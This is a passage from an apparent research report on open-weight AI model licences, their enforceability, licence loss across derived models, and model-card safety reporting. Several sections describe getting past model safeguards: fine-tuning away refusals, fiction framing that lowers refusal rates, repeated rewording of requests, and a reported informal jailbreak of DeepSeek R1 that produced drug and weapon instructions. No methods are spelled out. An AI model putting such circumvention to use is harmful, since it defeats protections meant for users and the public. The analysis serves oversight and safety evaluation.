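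McDuff and colleagues describe the adoption of use restrictions as increasing, which is true of the number of models but apparently not of their share. An earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), found that RAILs covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and 24.0%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Between the two studies, the number roughly doubled while the share halved. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier study counted 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence separately and the later one groups all licences with use restrictions together. Adding the Llama models to the earlier figure would make the fall in share slightly larger.

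Both studies count a widely used model the same as an abandoned experiment. In January 2024, RAILs were the second most common type of licence by number of models but only fourth by downloads. They were especially common among image generators, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion. One popular model can greatly affect these counts because everyone who publishes a modified version is supposed to keep the original's restrictions.

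The 2025 study also looked at what people choose when they write their own licence. The researchers ran a website that generated RAILs, and visitors created 308 between March 2024 and May 2025, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type allowed only research use. The licences most often forbade deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware. Clauses about warfare, injury and death were the least common. The researchers suspect that people left these out because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing deaths.

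These choices are limited evidence of what developers prefer. The website put 10 clauses into every licence and offered 15 more as options, so only the optional ones reflect a preference, and about half of the users didn't customise the list. The sample also included only people who had sought out a RAIL. The result still suggests that developers tend to forbid the harms they can easily picture, which may not be the worst ones.

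### What Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open ask of users

On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company had promised an open-source licence, according to The Indian Express, but wrote its own. The short licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* starts with a grant like the MIT licence's, allowing people to use, modify and sell the model "without restriction", followed by five numbered sections.

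| Section | What Moonshot requires | Kind of term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the copyright and permission notices in every copy | Attribution |
| 1 | Obey applicable laws and regulations | Safety, at most |
| 2 | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement before any commercial use, if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months | Commercial |
| 3 | Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" | Commercial |
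| 4 | Nothing; it exempts internal use, and use through Moonshot or its certified partners, from sections 2 and 3 | Commercial |
| 5 | Accept the model and its output "as is", with no liability for Moonshot | Legal protection |

Sections 2 and 3 both set a $20 million revenue threshold, but over different periods. Section 2 uses a corporate group's total revenue over a year, and applies only if some part of the group sells access to models. Section 3 uses monthly revenue, so it affects far larger businesses.

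The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence, whose only addition was the display rule. The K3 terms add a separate agreement for large hosting businesses.

The only remaining safety commitment is one sentence requiring users to obey the law. The same rule is the first of BigScience's 13 restrictions, so Moonshot has in effect kept one and left out the other 12. The rule has some value because it makes a crime committed with the model a breach of the licence as well, which might give Moonshot grounds to act. But users had to obey the law anyway, and the rule places no obligation on Moonshot. It also adds nothing where no law applies, as may be the case for unlabelled machine-generated text, and what it prohibits varies by country.

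Two of the commercial terms could help safety indirectly. Unlike Harrow's insurance customer, a customer who sees the name "Kimi K3" on a product knows which model she is dealing with. And since large hosting companies must negotiate with Moonshot, Moonshot could ask them to monitor for misuse. The published licence doesn't require such monitoring, however, and smaller companies don't have to negotiate or display the name.

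Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 on similar commercial terms. A company whose group earns more than $20 million in 12 months must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express. Developers may use the model to train smaller ones.

*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the licence in one sentence, which says that "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. It discusses safety under a different heading and in engineering language. Meta reports that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds for release under the company's own framework. The company refers readers to the model card for results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

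Much of Meta's public messaging about Llama focused on what users must not do. In the Muse announcement, Meta mentions no forbidden uses and instead asks readers to rely on what it did to the model before release. This is arguably more honest about how little control a developer has after release. But Meta's claims are about the model as released, and Meta also advertises how easily developers can train it further.

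The revenue threshold applies to large hosting businesses, which are easy to find because they have addresses, lawyers and published accounts. Meta also promotes Muse Spark Open as a model that people can run at home on two Apple desktop computers, and someone who does so has no dealings with Meta. The threshold was not intended to prevent misuse by home users and does not do so.

A developer can include both commercial terms and a list of forbidden uses, as Amazon does in its licence for Ergo. So the commercial terms don't explain why Moonshot left out such a list. Moonshot could have added one with little effort, though it would then have had to decide whether to enforce it.

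### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers think a licence should never list prohibited uses. Under the Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition of open-source software, a licence must not restrict a program's use in any field, such as business or genetic research. The organisation applied the same principle in its definition of open-source AI, which requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

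Defenders of this position can oppose harassment and still object that a broad ban also stops legitimate work. BigScience's medical clause covers careful hospitals as well as fraudulent clinics, and its clause on the administration of justice could affect legal aid groups as well as police forces. BigScience answers that people with harmless uses can ask for an exception, but the Open Source Initiative wants users not to have to ask. A student in another country may not know whom to ask, and the developer may no longer exist. Restrictions also accumulate, because a product that combines several models inherits the restrictions on each one.

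The drafters of the RAILs mostly accept the point about names. BigScience uses "open" to mean free access and redistribution, and McDuff and colleagues say they use "OpenRAIL" specifically to distinguish these licences from open-source ones. They add that use restrictions should be optional, not required. The RAIL drafters disagree with the Open Source Initiative about whether a developer should want use restrictions.

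One of their two main reasons is Muñoz Ferrandis's point that worried developers might otherwise keep their models closed. In the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers who had used RAILs. A common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. But everyone interviewed had already chosen a RAIL, and several of the study's authors had helped to develop or promote the licences, so we can't tell from the interviews how many models would have stayed private without RAILs. Plenty of developers evidently feel able to release models with no restrictions.

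The other reason is that laws are slow and general, while a developer knows its own model's weaknesses. The researchers give the example of a translation system that makes many mistakes. It may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical or legal documents, and a legislator could hardly write a rule for each such system. This is a good argument for telling users about the weakness but a less convincing one for a ban, because a warning in the model card would inform careful users just as well, and careless users may ignore both. A ban is more useful against people who understand the danger and intend harm, if someone enforces it.

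The objection applies equally to commercial limits. Business Standard lists Llama's restrictions on commercial use among the reasons it fails the Open Source Initiative's definition, alongside its forbidden uses and the lack of information about training data. Kimi K3's revenue threshold also makes it fail the definition, even though its licence has no list of forbidden uses. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than open source.

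### Attempts at a standard text

People on both sides of this argument dislike the growing number of custom licences. One developer interviewed by McDuff and colleagues said it was hard for anyone to tell "license A and B" apart. Another said licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it didn't have. The researchers found 22 different restrictions among 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

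McDuff and colleagues recommend "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a fixed set of clauses without rewriting them. A medical project could add a clause about diagnosis, for example, and readers would recognise its wording from other licences. Their website lets developers create licences this way and gives each licence an identifier so that others can look up which clauses its author selected. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard for responsible AI licensing, IEEE 2840, which McDuff and colleagues expect to make licences more consistent and easier to track. With common wording, a developer building a product on three models would not have to compare three definitions of harassment, but would still not know whether people comply with the licences.

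The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, is trying to standardise a permissive licence for AI models. It released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, on 28 May 2026. OpenMDW addresses a problem with applying MIT and Apache 2.0 to models. Those licences were written for software, which copyright clearly protects, but copyright may not protect weights at all. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data", which leaves people unsure what a copyright licence for it allows them to do.

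OpenMDW grants rights under patent, database and trade secret law as well as copyright. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, explained when it introduced the first version that the licence does not restrict fields of use or the model's output. Users must keep the licence text and copyright notices, and they lose their rights if they start a patent lawsuit over the material. According to IntuitionLabs, NVIDIA has released at least one Nemotron model under version 1.1.

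OpenMDW gives users legal clarity but sets no rules for their conduct, so a developer that chooses it has to make any safety commitment in another document. The licence can also cover that document. PyTorch lists model cards among the materials a developer can release under OpenMDW, and anyone who redistributes the model may then rewrite the card or leave it out.

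## Whether use restrictions bind anyone

A developer can enforce a use restriction through copyright or contract. Anyone who copies a copyrighted work needs the owner's permission, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that developers of open-weight models probably can't rely on copyright and can rely on contract only in limited cases. They write about American law but cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in model weights under Canadian and EU law.

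### Copyright in the weights

An open-source software licence has force because copying someone else's program without permission is normally infringement. American courts have let owners sue people who break the licence's conditions. A model licence works the same way only if copying the weights without permission would also be infringement.

Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that copyright covers model weights. First, copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a person who only writes a prompt is generally not the author of what an AI system produces. Training a model is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the weights. Second, American copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights may fall under that exclusion because they are the numbers a computer uses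 to turn an input into an output.

A developer could reply that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although people can't normally read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

The developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. But American law protects a collection only if someone chose or arranged its contents creatively, and gathering whatever is available on the internet probably doesn't qualify. The developer would also have to argue that the model contains its training data, which authors suing AI companies claim and the companies deny. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

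All this is a prediction about what courts will decide. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, share the doubts about weights but note that there is no settled precedent. If the prediction is right, careful drafting can't help much. BigCode granted rights on the condition that users obey its list of forbidden uses, but this gives it little leverage if users never needed those rights.

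### Notice and agreement

Without copyright, a developer needs a contract to bind users. American courts generally enforce terms that a user had to accept by clicking, but are sceptical of terms behind a link that the user had no reason to notice. Meta and Stability AI now require people to click to accept their terms before downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from their official pages, so they probably have a contract with those people.

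Developers have no contract with someone who gets a copy of a model from a volunteer's page that asks for no agreement. A Responsible AI License (RAIL) requires the volunteer to pass the use restrictions on, but if the volunteer ignores that duty, only the volunteer has broken a promise under contract law, because the next user never made one. The developer could sue the volunteer, but winning damages from an individual would not stop the people already using the copy.

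An acceptable use policy published separately from the licence is even less likely to bind users. Chae and colleagues explain that an open-source licence doesn't need the user's agreement because it only gives permission. Prohibitions require the user to give something up, so they need agreement, and people can't agree to a document they have had no reasonable chance to see. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, so a company could build a business on Qwen without learning that the policy exists.

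Even a user who clicked "I accept" might have a defence. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, including some contract claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. The federal appeals court in New York has blocked some such claims, while the one in Chicago has been much more willing to enforce the contract.

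Henderson and Lemley think safety rules are more likely to be enforceable than rules against building competing models. A ban on impersonating people, for instance, is about deception and privacy more than copying. They also expect specific rules to be easier to enforce than vague ones, so BigScience's ban on impersonation would presumably be easier to defend than its ban on disparaging others.

### A policy beside Apache 2.0

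A use policy paired with a standard open-source licence may not bind even a user who has read both. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work, and its conditions for redistribution don't include avoiding particular uses. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence doesn't accommodate a separate policy and will often override it.

They may be overstating this. As they acknowledge, Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly forbid use restrictions, and if a user also clicked to accept the policy, a court might treat it as a separate agreement. Like the argument about copyright in weights, this one rests on a reading of the law, not a decided case about a model. The rules on notice are better established because American courts have applied them to websites for years.

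Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with the use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction and make the policy much harder to miss, but it would not create copyright in the weights or bind someone who received the model without the licence.

### What developers have enforced

As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Developers had opportunities to do so, because people had modified openly available image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences almost universally prohibit. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The case relied on California's unfair competition law, so it didn't depend on the licences or on the developers' cooperation.

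In 2023, Meta tried to stop the spread of its first Llama model by sending copyright takedown notices to unofficial pages hosting it, but gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. The notices were meant to control who distributed the model, not how people used it. OpenAI had a much easier task in January 2024, when it closed the account of a developer who had used its hosted model to imitate the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

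Large AI companies can afford lawyers, so cost alone doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers may fear the precedent a lawsuit would set. Many train their models on text from websites whose own terms forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its terms would help those websites sue it, while one that lost would find its terms harder to enforce against anyone. The deterrent effect BigScience hopes for is weaker if the companies best able to sue have good reasons not to. Henderson and Lemley also expect that companies that do sue will target competitors well before people who cause harm.

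### How terms disappear

Use restrictions can also disappear from the licence when someone builds a new model from an existing one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the site's records of which model each one was built from. The licences differed in 15% of the 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models they compared. Most changes were broadly from Llama, Gemma and RAIL licences towards permissive and other open-source ones. When a derived model dropped Google's Gemma licence, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

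A derived model's card was also about half as long as its parent's, on average. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The 15% figure is not a rate of violations, because it includes harmless changes, such as from MIT to Apache 2.0, and over 60% of the licences reported on the site are permissive ones with no use restrictions.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models to the software that uses them. They collected data on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects using any of 9,112 popular ones. They checked that each project's code loaded the model, to exclude projects that only mentioned it in a comment. This left about 140,000 projects using 6,999 models.

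In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because it dropped restrictive terms. In most of these cases, or about 30% of all links, the model had a machine-learning licence, such as a RAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one. The rest mainly involved other terms, such as bans on commercial use.

The result depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules to the same data, the rate fell to 3.2%, because those rules take little account of restrictions written for AI. The researchers' own method may count too many conflicts. A programmer can usually put her own code under MIT if she also includes the model's terms, so a permissive label doesn't prove a breach. Jewitt and colleagues also found that application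 developers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests that carelessness is a bigger cause than genuine incompatibility.

Members of the same research group published two more audits in 2026. One, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), examined cases where a dataset, a model trained on it and an application using the model all had permissive labels. "Permissive-washing" is the researchers' term for using such a label without supplying the licence text and copyright notice that make it usable. Of the 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. The researchers then followed 2,104 links from the few models with complete paperwork to applications. The application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them.

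That audit didn't measure compliance with use restrictions, since permissive licences have none. But keeping the notice is almost the only condition of the MIT licence, and most developers didn't meet it. It would be surprising if they were more careful with a RAIL, which requires much more.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (July 2026) measured "licence laundering", the loss or change of legal terms as people build on each other's work. They traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Where the licences were known, an application built on a model with a machine-learning licence kept that type of licence only 4.2% of the time. The rate was even lower for BigCode's StarCoder, despite its carefully worded conditions. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a recognised licence,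 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

| Study | Links examined | What counted as a loss | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Parent model to derived model, any licence | Any change of licence | 15.0% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Model to application, any licence | A conflict between the two licences | 35.5% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | Fully documented permissive model to application | A missing copyright notice | 94.2% |
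| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | Model with a machine-learning licence to application | No machine-learning licence on the application | 95.8% |

The 35.5% figure covers all links, including those from permissive models with no restrictions to lose, while the 95.8% figure covers only models that had a machine-learning licence. For such models alone, the 2025 study found that just 0.4% of applications kept the licence type. The remaining gap between 0.4% and 4.2% may come from the samples, because the July audit included only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

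Three of the four studies come from one group using similar methods, so they don't independently confirm one another. All four cover only labels and documents, not whether anyone used the software for a forbidden purpose.

### From Gemma-type terms to an MIT app

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, releases a model on terms like those Laufer and colleagues quote from the Gemma licence. Anyone who shares the model or a version of it must include a copy of the agreement, and nobody may use the model for sexually explicit content, including sexual chatbots. Tarn's model card also reports how often the model refused requests for such content.

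Ines, a programmer, clicks to accept the terms and fine-tunes the model on romance novels. She uploads the result with an MIT licence label and an automatically generated model card. A start-up builds her version into a companion app that sends customers flirtatious messages, and sexually explicit ones on request.

| Promise | On Tarn's page | On Ines's page | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may build a sexual chatbot | Yes | No | No |
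| Every recipient will get Tarn's terms | Yes | No | No |
| The model refused a stated share of sexual requests | Yes | No, and probably no longer true | No |
| Anyone may use the model for any purpose | No | Yes, through the MIT label | Perhaps, in a list of software notices |
| The start-up's own rules for customers | No | No | Yes |

A customer therefore sees only the start-up's promises, and perhaps a copy of the MIT licence, and has no reason to suspect that the app breaks anyone's rules. If Ines's page still names the model she started from, the start-up's engineers could find out that the app does, but only by following the link and reading Tarn's terms.

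Ines agreed to pass the terms on and didn't, so Tarn may have a contract claim against her. The start-up running the sexual chatbot agreed only to the MIT licence, so whether the ban reaches it depends on whether Tarn has copyright in the weights, which is unsettled. If Tarn does, the start-up is infringing even though it relied on Ines's label in good faith, because she couldn't give permission she didn't have. If Tarn doesn't, it probably has no claim against the start-up.

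### Enforcement without a court

Restrictions might still change behaviour if hosting sites, company lawyers and other developers take them seriously. Chae and colleagues suggest making people acknowledge the rules before they download a model, letting users report misuse, giving responsible developers more visibility, and having platforms remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. A platform can remove or restrict a model under its own rules, whether or not copyright protects the weights. For example, it could remove Ines's upload even if Tarn would lose in court.

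Chae and colleagues present these as proposals and give no evidence that they work. The known evidence on removal is not very encouraging. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has continued to circulate after its removal, though taking a file down does make it harder for casual users to find.

Use restrictions probably have the best chance of being followed at companies, where lawyers weigh the risk of being sued. Henderson and Lemley accept that a business may obey terms that may be unenforceable just to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would win. They also cite research on contracts in general, which found that people feel they should keep an agreement even when the law wouldn't enforce it.

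The audits can't properly test this, because they cover publicly shared code and many commercial products are private. Large organisations may not handle licences well, though. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google and Microsoft. Only seven of the 462 had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Even careful lawyers can only enforce terms they see, and the start-up's lawyer would have seen "MIT" and approved it.

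The best evidence that norms can help comes from copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require people who share a modified version to do so on the same terms. In the July 2026 audit, copyleft terms survived 39.0% of steps from model to application, compared with 4.2% for machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for tracking copyleft for decades, but nothing comparable for use restrictions. Some of those applications may have used a copyleft licence for unrelated reasons, so the comparison probably makes copyleft look more effective than it is. Still, it somewhat supports Muñoz Ferrandis's hope that use restrictions could become a norm if developers learn to recognise them and tools check for them. For now, Jewitt and colleagues advise anyone who needs compliance to use contracts or restrict who can download the model.

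Developers also undermine the norm of following use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice, even though their terms forbade such use. A user who gets a helpful answer has little reason to think the developer meant the rule seriously.

Restrictions that nobody enforces in court can still do harm, because the people most likely to obey them are often people the developer doesn't need to stop. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids users to circumvent safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers have complained that terms like this discourage them from testing released models. The clause is unlikely to deter someone making fake sexual images, so its main effect may be to reduce the outside testing that open weights are supposed to make possible.

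## Model cards and safety test results

Developers usually report safety tests in a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, while they were at Google. According to Chae and colleagues, Hugging Face adopted it after Mitchell and her colleagues moved there, and a card on the site is now a text file with a header of basic facts. The standard templates include sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave these out, and many write very little.

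### From a disclaimer to a reproducible test

The least a developer can offer is a disclaimer. Harrow Labs might write this in the card for Harrow-1:

> Harrow-1 may generate harmful content. Users should take appropriate precautions.

No test could contradict this, and it would be equally true of almost any language model. An engineer who reads it doesn't learn which harms to expect or which precautions would help. Harrow could instead write:

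> We gave Harrow-1 (version 1.0, uncompressed) 100 dangerous requests from a public test set, once each, in English, with no filter running. Two people judged the answers using the attached instructions. The model refused 96. When we put the same requests inside a fictional story, it refused 71. We did not test other languages.

An outsider can repeat this test. The version matters because a compressed copy of the model may behave differently. Because the test used no filter, the result applies to the file on the download page. The judging instructions define what counts as a refusal in unclear cases, such as when the model declines but then gives half the answer. The figure for fictional stories may be the most useful part, since it shows the engineer where the model refuses less reliably.

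A model card that reports 96 refusals out of 100 dangerous requests, each tried once, gives only a rough estimate of the model's refusal rate. If the requests are a fair sample of the dangerous requests people make, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. Someone who tries 20 wordings of a request, with an independent 4% chance of success each time, has a 56% chance (1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests however people word them. Still, a card that leaves out the number of attempts can make a model seem much harder to misuse than it is.

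A developer can also disclose more than a disclaimer but less than a reproducible test. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, DeepSeek states in its general documentation that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. The statement does not include which model version DeepSeek tested or what it found.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card of some kind, 425 stated a licence, 376 had what the researchers call safety-specific fields, and 106 referred to an acceptable use policy.

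The researchers counted use policies for 106 of the 500 models. They left out Alibaba's usage policy, which would have added its 96 Qwen models and brought the total to 202, because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. That is reasonable in a study of what people can learn from a download page, but it means that 106 understates the number of models whose developers have published rules.

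To compare how much the cards discuss safety, Chae and colleagues searched them for words in 12 risk categories from a framework by NIST, the American standards agency. Information security came up most often, in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256 and harmful bias in 183.

Meta's and Google's cards contained many of these words, while Qwen's contained few. The researchers also used software to compare the full text of the cards and found that those from the same developer tended to resemble one another. Some resemblance is inevitable because companies reuse their own templates. Still, how much a reader learns about safety seems to depend mostly on the developer's habits.

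The amount of detail in a model card does not seem to depend on how many people use the model. Chae and colleagues found that a model's downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords in its card (R² < 0.01). Cards for the widely used DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models ranged from sparse to extensive.

The researchers conclude from this that demand doesn't drive documentation. However, all 500 models are extremely popular by the site's standards, so comparing them with each other can miss a difference between popular models and obscure ones. Of the 500, 85% stated a licence, compared with about 38% in the licence survey of 1.7 million Hugging Face models. The gap suggests that popular models are better documented than the rest, although stating a licence is not the same as reporting safety tests.

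### What the keyword search misses

The search counted a card in a category if it contained at least one word from that category's list, and some of the words are very common. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes every word starting with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that advertises "multilingual capabilities" would count towards both. These were the two most frequent categories, with 256 and 288 cards respectively, but the counts don't establish how many cards discuss weapons or hacking. The list for obscene and abusive content includes "synthetic", which developers often use to describe machine-generated training data, and an instruction to set up a "Python environment" would match the list for environmental impact.

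The lists also omit some words that a real test report is likely to contain, including "refuse", "safety" and "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). Harrow's detailed test would match only through "dangerous", while a vague warning about bias, privacy, security and misinformation would match four times.

The survey covers only the cards, so a developer that published thorough tests in a separate paper but didn't describe them in the card would look careless. The survey is therefore better evidence of whether developers publish cards, licences and policies than of the quality of what they write about safety.

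Chae and colleagues make two criticisms that don't depend on the counts. They found that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers without explaining what the developer tested or what kind of attack made the model fail, and that developers rarely describe in a standard way how other AI models influenced theirs. They call the second a hidden heritage problem. A developer may train a model on text generated by another company's model, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other model's refusals, blind spots and tone, and a company building on the new model has no way of knowing where they came from.

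### The proposed safety card

As a remedy, Chae and colleagues drafted a form called a safety card for developers to fill in. It covers the model's identity and origins, how the developer trained it to behave safely, how it behaved in tests, and what nobody has tested. They left out abstract principles such as fairness and explainability in favor of statements a reader could check.

In the section on misuse, a developer records what the model did when testers made a harmful request directly, reworded it, framed it as fiction, or built up to it over several messages. A sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". The developer also gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another AI model judged the answers. The type of judge matters because an AI model may make mistakes when judging.

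The heritage section covers the model's direct ancestors and any model that supplied training data or feedback. If an AI system provided the feedback, the developer states how much of it, if any, people checked.

Another part covers risks specific to open weights. In it, the developer states whether its own tests showed that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards and, if so, how and with how much effort. Knowing the effort would help a company decide whether to rely on the model's refusals, but publishing a working method could help attackers. A sensible developer would probably describe the method only in general terms, which makes the entry harder to check.

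The card doesn't always require checkable statements, despite the preference for them. Numerical benchmarks are optional, because Chae and colleagues consider it more important to know where a model's behaviour came from. Many entries are tick-boxes, such as one confirming that the model avoids medical diagnosis without disclaimers. A developer could tick that box whether it had tested the model with three questions or three thousand. The card has other fields for evaluation details, but these can be left blank.

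Anyone who modifies a model is supposed to write a new safety card or update the old one, and to repeat the safety tests after significant changes. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. This would prevent Harrow's 96% from appearing beside a compressed copy that refuses far less. It also requires work from the people who now do the least, since many derived models have automatically generated cards and Harrow's volunteer wrote two lines.

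Chae and colleagues expect critics to say that compulsory disclosure is expensive and rarely informs anyone, as research on privacy notices and nutrition labels has found. They answer that model cards are read by developers with technical knowledge, not ordinary consumers, and that companies that disclose too little may bring stricter regulation on themselves. The first point is only partly convincing, because a small team comparing ten models may not read ten long forms any more carefully than people read privacy notices, even if its engineers can understand a refusal rate. The researchers partly concede this, and say there should be just enough detail to alert readers to the risks.

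Critics might also object that developers will report only flattering results. Chae and colleagues agree that any self-reported document has this weakness. They think problems would be harder to hide if the model card, use policy and licence had to be consistent, and they recommend outside audits and checks by hosting platforms. Consistency seems a weak safeguard, because one company can write three consistent documents that are all overly optimistic. Audits and platform checks would be stronger because they involve someone other than the developer.

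Some researchers fear that disclosure rules would create extra burdens. Supporters of the rules reply that disclosure costs little and that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty. Filling in a model card would be cheap for a developer that had already run the safety tests, but running them for the first time could be expensive for a university group.

Nobody yet knows whether better model cards reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse across models with more and less complete documentation, but acknowledge that it would be hard to show that the documentation caused any difference. Careful developers might both write better cards and build safer models.

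### Tests of the weights alone

A developer that offers a model both as a service and as a download can truthfully report very different safety results for the same model. Suppose Harrow repeats its test of 100 dangerous requests under three conditions:

| What Harrow tests | Requests answered | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|
| Its hosted service, with a filter | 1 | Customers of the service |
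| The released weights, with no filter | 4 | A company running its own copy |
| The weights after Harrow's staff have trained away the refusals | 90 | Anyone estimating what a capable attacker could do |

If Harrow published only the first result, the insurer would expect a quarter as many dangerous answers as its own copy would give.

In a 2025 paper in the journal Nature, DeepSeek reported safety results for R1 with and without an external "risk control system". The system screens conversations on DeepSeek's hosted service and does not come with the downloadable model. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the model with the system much more highly.

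The combination may also be weaker than DeepSeek's rating suggests. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites DeepSeek's own figures, in which jailbreaks succeeded on R1 up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff at the China Media Project, a research group, then tried R1 on DeepSeek's website, where the risk control system was presumably running, and got instructions for making drugs and weapons in about five minutes. This informal check didn't count failed attempts, so it can't establish how often the system fails, but it does show that people could get past it with little effort. When the same group tried one of the prompts on OpenAI's service, OpenAI closed their accounts, which no developer can do to someone running a downloaded model.

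The paper came out about eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights. People who downloaded the model in the meantime had to decide how to protect their products without the paper's safety test results.

In the table's third condition, the number of refusals is not very informative because an attacker can train nearly all of them away. How much useful help the model can give once it complies matters more. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss. It concluded in the model card that even a version modified for misuse fell short of "High" capability, and its researchers published a companion study of this worst case. They compared the modified model with other models in biology and cybersecurity. It performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had also judged to be below "High". Compared with other open-weight models, it offered at most a slight increase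 in biological capability.

OpenAI's estimate is much more relevant to open release than a refusal rate, because it covers the harm that could follow once the safeguards are gone. But it compares the model with existing open models. If each developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last one, the danger can grow a great deal without any single release seeming to add much. The estimate also reflects the best attack OpenAI's staff could manage in 2025. The weights will still be available when attackers have better methods, so the estimate may prove too optimistic over time.

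### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of their models. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched a published result to a specific model in 31 cases and found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures too general to count.

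Arab48 reports that the firm's researchers read model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a model if they found a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Harrow's 96 refusals would therefore count. A general statement that the company had trained or tested its model for safety was not enough, so DeepSeek's statement that it runs safety evaluations would not count.

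SemiAnalysis used a far stricter standard than a keyword search, which helps explain why 75% of the cards in Chae and colleagues' sample had safety fields while only 3.6% of the releases SemiAnalysis checked had safety test results. The samples are also very different. Chae and colleagues looked at the most popular models from any country, whereas SemiAnalysis looked at every release it could find from nine Chinese companies, including 116 research models.

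SemiAnalysis's method of counting releases also lowers the percentage, because the firm did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a company releases every model family in four sizes, each with a basic version and a chat version. If it thoroughly tests only the largest chat version in each family and publishes all the results, it gets credit for one release in eight, or 12.5%.

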